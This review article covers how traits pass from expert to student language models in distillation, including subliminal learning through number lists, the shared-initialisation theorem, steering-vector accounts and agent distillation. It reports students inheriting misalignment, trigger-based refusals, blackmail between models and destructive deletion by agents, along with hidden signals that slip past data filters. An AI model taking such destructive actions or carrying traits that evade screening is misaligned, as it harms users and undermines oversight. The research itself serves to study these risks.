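A student can learn caution from an expert, but this depends on the kind of caution. In Tang and Yen's experiment, students followed their experts when a company's goals conflicted with people's safety, but did not consistently follow them in refusing harmful requests. The refusal result is weak evidence that refusals don't transfer, because the experts refused about equally often, leaving little difference for students to learn. The cautious students also became less willing to pursue a goal when only property was at risk, which suggests they learned a general reluctance as well as concern for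 people.

A student can also learn refusals selectively. *SafeSteer* (2026) used an expert adjusted to refuse almost everything, including nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. The student became safer by learning from this expert but did not start refusing the harmless instructions.

Refusals that depend on a rare condition are much harder to pass on through text. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained experts to refuse whenever a prompt contained a trigger made of common words such as "name" and "difference". The experts refused 99–100% of such prompts. Students trained on the text of the experts' answers to everyday instructions refused at most 3%, but students trained to match the experts' probabilities on the same instructions refused between 19% and 86%. For example, a single trigger word might raise an expert's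 probability of refusing from almost zero to 1%. That increase would always appear in the probabilities but usually not in a single recorded answer.

Skill did pass through text in the same study. An expert trained on a set of school science questions raised the smallest Qwen student's score on new ones from 50.0% to 57.3%, although the student saw only answers to everyday instructions. With an expert that lacked that training, the student scored 49.2%. The Gemma students, which started with much higher scores, gained less than one percentage point.

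Later safety training can repair some of the damage from a bad expert. Tang and Yen trained students of an ordinary expert and of a harm-accepting expert on pairs of better and worse answers. The harm-accepting expert's Qwen2.5-7B student then avoided harm 39% of the time, up from 31%, and its Granite student 66%, up from 28%. The ordinary expert's students also improved, to 52% and 73%, so they still avoided harm more often. After supervised fine-tuning on safety data, another common method, all four students avoided harm less than 8% of the time and complied with far more harmful requests.

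## Can a trait pass through data that never mentions it?

Deleting the training answers that display a trait often fails, because the student can pick up the trait from the answers that remain. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case in which the remaining answers were only lists of numbers, and the student still acquired the expert's trait. They called this effect *subliminal learning*, and *Nature* published the work in April 2026.

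### Owls and numbers

The main experiment works as follows:

1. Instruct a language model to love owls. This model is the expert.
2. Give the expert a few numbers and ask it to continue the list. Repeat this thousands of times.
3. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining replies, without the instruction about owls. This copy is the student.
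5. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes one student that named its expert's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. A control student, whose expert had no favourite, named that animal or tree 12% of the time. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with cats and the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The model named cats 3.1% of the time before training, 2.9% after training on an ordinary model's numbers, and 91.1% after training on numbers from an expert that favoured cats.

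Cloud and colleagues found the same effect when the expert wrote computer code or worked through mathematics problems. They also used a misaligned expert, trained on insecure code, that gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Students trained on its number lists gave harmful answers too, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Students also became misaligned when they saw only correct and harmless-looking reasoning about mathematics from a misaligned expert, while students of well-behaved experts did not.

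The numbers might contain a reference to owls that the filter missed. Cloud and colleagues looked for one by reading examples, asking language models to classify the lists, and putting the lists in a model's prompt. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait.

Stronger evidence is that numbers from an expert based on GPT-4.1 nano affected students based on the same model but not students based on Qwen2.5. If the lists referred to owls in a way that any model could learn, the Qwen2.5 students should have learned the trait too. Transfer also failed between most pairs of GPT models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same saved set of weights.

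### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about an expert and a student that start with the same weights. The expert's weights then change slightly as it acquires a trait. If the student takes one small enough step of gradient descent towards the expert's outputs, that step does not move it away from the expert, whatever inputs the student trains on.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out the core of the proof in a short form. Let θ₀ be the shared initial weights and θ₀ + Δ the expert's weights. The matrix J records how much each output on the training inputs changes when each weight changes slightly. For small Δ, the expert's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the loss is half the squared difference between the outputs and the step size is η, the student's weights change by

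$$\delta = \eta J^\top J\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\cdot\delta = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The last expression is a square, so it can't be negative, which means the student's step never points away from the expert's. If the expert acquired its trait by one gradient step on its own loss, then to a first approximation the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged.

A model with only two weights, u and v, shows how this can happen. Its preference for owls is u + v, and its answer to a number question is 2u − v. The expert and the student both start with u = v = 0. Training the expert to prefer owls moves both of its weights to 0.1, which changes its answer to the number question from 0 to 0.1. The student trains only on that answer. After one training step with a step size of 0.1, the student has u = 0.02 and v = −0.01. Its preference for owls has risen from 0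 to 0.01, and its distance from the expert's weights has fallen from 0.141 to 0.136, even though v moved away from the expert's value.

A step size of 1 would overshoot and increase the distance to 0.224, which is why the theorem requires a small step. If the answer to the number question were u − v, the expert's answer would still be 0 and the student would not move. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that the student doesn't move away.

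The argument fails if the two models start from different weights. Most of the difference between their outputs then comes from their starting points, and a weight that affects the preference for owls in one network may do something else in the other.

### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this with a network that had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. They trained the expert on labelled digits, using only the ten digit outputs. The extra outputs changed anyway, because all 13 depend on the same hidden layers.

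The student started from the expert's initial weights and learned only to match the expert's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It never saw a digit, a label or the expert's digit outputs. It then classified an average of 55% of real digits correctly over 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing.

In Li and colleagues' version, the student reached 75.2% accuracy when it started with the expert's initial weights and 9.5% when it started with different ones. They also trained students by changing only the shared hidden layers, which gave 73.1%, or only the weights specific to the extra outputs, which gave 8.4%. The student therefore learned to recognise digits through the layers that both sets of outputs share.

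### Many steps and sampled text

The theorem covers a single training step, but students take thousands. Kitkana and Arora checked each step of the digit student's training and found that 78% pointed at least slightly towards better digit recognition. The average alignment was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. When they removed this small component from every step, the student matched the extra outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10.1%. Most of what the student learned about digits therefore came from a weak but consistent component of its training steps.

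The push may not last. Zhang and Chen found that students learned less once the expert had moved too far from the shared starting point. They also trained experts to recognise both digits and clothing, made them confuse trousers with sandals, and had students copy only the digit outputs. A student with a small, fully connected network confused trousers with sandals 41% as often as its expert did, while one with a convolutional network, a common design for images, picked up almost none of the confusion.

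A student language model usually trains on text sampled from the expert's probabilities instead of on the probabilities themselves. The student's first training step, averaged over many samples, is the same as if it had seen the probabilities, but a step based on a single sample can point away from the expert. Filtering the text changes that average, and the theorem doesn't cover filtered text.

The theorem applies directly only to experts that acquired their trait through training. The expert in the owl experiment loves owls because of an instruction, so its weights are the same as the original model's and Δ is zero. Cloud and colleagues found transfer from both kinds of expert.

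Finally, the theorem assumes plain gradient descent, while engineers usually train language models with methods such as Adam, which rescale the update to each weight. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that preferences passed only when they used rescaling and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that neither condition is necessary in models that have not been trained as assistants.

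### How can numbers carry a preference?

One explanation is that certain *tokens*, the fragments of text a model writes one at a time, are linked. A model calculates scores for tens of thousands of tokens from only a few thousand internal numbers, so the scores can't all vary independently. In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025) suggested that raising the score of "owl" also raises that of "087". An owl-loving expert would then write "087" slightly more often, and a student that learned this habit would also come to favour "owl". They tested such links without any training, and found that telling Qwen2.5-7B it loved the number 23 raised its probability of choosing cats as its favourite animal from 1% to 90%.

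Linked tokens can't be the whole explanation. When Zur and colleagues stopped the expert from writing improbable tokens, transfer still succeeded about 28% of the time, down from 60%. Cloud and colleagues had found that rearranging the numbers within each reply greatly reduced transfer, even though no numbers were removed. Blank and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and colleagues in which preferences passed even without linked tokens in the training data.

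Schrodi and colleagues instead traced the signal to *divergence tokens*, the few places where experts with different preferences would write different tokens. For example, an owl-loving expert and a cat-loving expert might both continue "10, 20, 30" with "40", so that token would carry no information about either preference. In the main test, as summarised in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026), most of the transfer disappeared when the student's training skipped the divergence tokens. This locates the signal but doesn't explain why choosing one number over another should make a student like owls.

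Blank and colleagues offer an answer based on *steering vectors*. At each layer, a language model represents the text as a long list of numbers, its activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that can push the model's behaviour towards a trait when added to the activations. They measured how the instruction to love an animal shifted the expert's activations on average. Training on the number lists the expert generated shifted the student's activations in a similar direction.

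They then tested whether this direction caused the transfer. When they removed it from the expert's activations but kept the instruction, the expert's numbers passed on almost none of the preference. Adding it to a model without the instruction made that model's numbers pass on the preference. Undoing a trained student's shift along the learned direction removed more than half of the effect.

This account also helps explain why some preferences pass and others don't. Across 16 animals, a steering vector's power to create a preference directly was a good predictor of transfer, with a correlation of 0.75. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the model's preferences, and preferences for those animals didn't pass through numbers either.

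It may also explain the failures to pass a trait between different models. Adding an "owl" vector to a model makes it favour owls, but also changes which numbers it writes. A student based on the same model can reproduce those changes by learning the vector, and it then favours owls too. In another model, the owl vector changes the numbers differently, so learning it would not help the student predict the teacher's numbers.

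### Disagreement over the direction

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found a matching direction only in students whose experts had acquired their preference from a steering vector. Students of experts that had received an instruction acquired the preference about as strongly but showed no match. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) also reports that its method for recovering a vector from the data failed when the expert had received an instruction.

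The disagreement may come partly from how the researchers measured the direction. Blank and colleagues compared the student's shift with the shift the instruction itself caused. Hadley and Gultepe compared it with a vector they calculated by asking the model about 55 animals. But they also tried and failed to train a steering vector directly on an instructed expert's numbers, so measurement is unlikely to be the only cause.

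Both groups think the signal depends on quirks of the particular model. Hadley and Gultepe tested this by adding random noise to the original model's weights, then using the noisy model as both expert and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. If the numbers carried meaningful associations, such as the link between nine and a cat's lives, the noise should have weakened the transfer.

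Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied how the trait builds up during training in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*. They scored each number list by how much more probable it was with the expert's instruction than with neutral ones. The score hardly predicted the effect of training on a single list, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.27. But when they sorted the lists into ten groups and trained a student on each, the groups' average scores correlated at 0.77 to 0.85 with how far the students had moved towards the trait after 200 steps. Averaging over groups raises correlations, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, but the pattern resembles the weak, steady push in the digit classifier.

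Liu and colleagues also added a penalty whenever a student moved too far towards the trait. For students of an expert that gave malicious answers, the penalty cut the rate of such answers from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the number task. The method requires engineers to know which trait they want to block.

### Can it happen without a shared start?

The theorem shows that a shared starting point is enough for a small step in the right direction, but it doesn't show that one is necessary. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) compares a Qwen student and a Llama student, both trained on a million number lists from a cat-loving Qwen expert. The Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student named them in only a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

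*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports transfer even between models that differed in initial weights, training text, size or architecture. Perhaps models trained on similar text develop some of the same quirks. Traits can also pass between different models through ordinary answers, as date confusion and blackmail did between two Gemini models. But those answers may contain faint versions of the trait that any model could learn.

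### A topic or a preference?

A student may pick up the subject of an expert's preference without picking up whether the expert likes or dislikes it. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers generated by experts that either loved or hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, students of cat-loving experts named cats in 42% of answers and students of cat-hating experts did so in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The expert's attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite 65% of the time if their expert loved it and 3% if their expert hated it.

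In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that students sometimes came to prefer things similar to the expert's favourite. In an online discussion of *Subliminal Learning*, a member of the original team said that a student trained on numbers from an owl-loving expert might come to like other birds too. The team had also tried and failed to pass on a tendency to seek wealth.

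### A reproduction with open models

In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (September 2026), van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría reran the animal experiment with models anyone can download. They couldn't repeat the original GPT experiments because those models can no longer be fine-tuned, and they did not test misalignment.

The effect appeared again in Qwen2.5-7B and, more weakly, in Gemma 3 4B. Ministral 8B showed almost no effect. But Qwen students of experts that favored elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than control students did. About half of the Qwen students' answers about animals no longer properly answered the question, so the training had disrupted more than their preferences.

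Preferences for politicians passed to students more strongly than preferences for animals. A Qwen student answered "Donald Trump" about 78% of the time, compared with 0.06% for the control student. The effect was weaker when the experts wrote chess moves instead of numbers. Lists of single digits carried more of the signal than lists of three-digit numbers, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. A simple classifier could hardly tell the numbers written by an expert that preferred pandas from ordinary ones, scoring 0.53 where 0.5 is guessing.

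### An agent that deletes things

Many engineers train agents on records of other agents at work. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (April 2026) tested whether an unsafe habit could pass through such records. They trained a Llama 3.1 8B expert on 150 tasks where deleting something was the right action, until it deleted readily. The expert then produced 400 records of safe tasks, such as reading files and writing reports. They filtered out every record that mentioned deletion and trained a student based on the same Llama model on the rest.

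The student faced 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete something or take a milder action like archiving it. In one test, the student only wrote a plan. In another, it could investigate first, and its actions took effect in a simulated system.

One kind of control student learned from an expert trained on random harmless tasks. The other kind learned from an expert trained on the original 150 tasks, but with a reversible action in place of each deletion.

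| Model | Destructive choice first, plan only | Destructive choice first, acting over several turns | Episodes in which something was destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the deleting expert | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |
| Control: random harmless tasks | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Control: reversible actions | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |

The controls show that the deletion habit caused only part of the increase in the planning test. All the experts wrote short plans, which taught their students to commit to an action straight away, sometimes a destructive one. When students could investigate first, both kinds of control chose destructive actions about as rarely as the original model. The deleting expert's students still did so 20 percentage points more often than the reversible-action controls, which is the best estimate of how much of the habit passed to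 them.

The effect varied greatly between training runs. In the planning test, the three students of deleting experts chose destruction first in 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% of trials. Qwen students of the Llama experts averaged 25.5%, compared with 16.2% for the original Qwen model, but one of the three fell below the original. Students almost always obeyed when a task explicitly prohibited destruction. An expert that had learned to delete mainly after a trigger phrase did not pass on this behaviour. Similarly, trigger-dependent refusals rarely passed through text in Mansurov and colleagues' experiments.

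Stricter filtering did not reduce transfer. Dang and colleagues asked another language model to look for any hint of destruction in the filtered records, and it removed only one of 1,200. Such checks judge one record at a time, while a habit may show only in the statistics of the whole collection.

The filter may even have added to the signal. It removed 39–84% of the deleting experts' records but almost none of the controls', so which tasks remained could have carried information about the habit. This can't be the full explanation, because the habit also passed between larger models when the filter kept most of their records.

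Dang and colleagues could not identify what in the data transmitted the habit. The actions in the deleting experts' remaining records were, on average, slightly more cautious than those in the records of the reversible-action controls, so a student that simply copied the deleting experts' actions should have become more careful.
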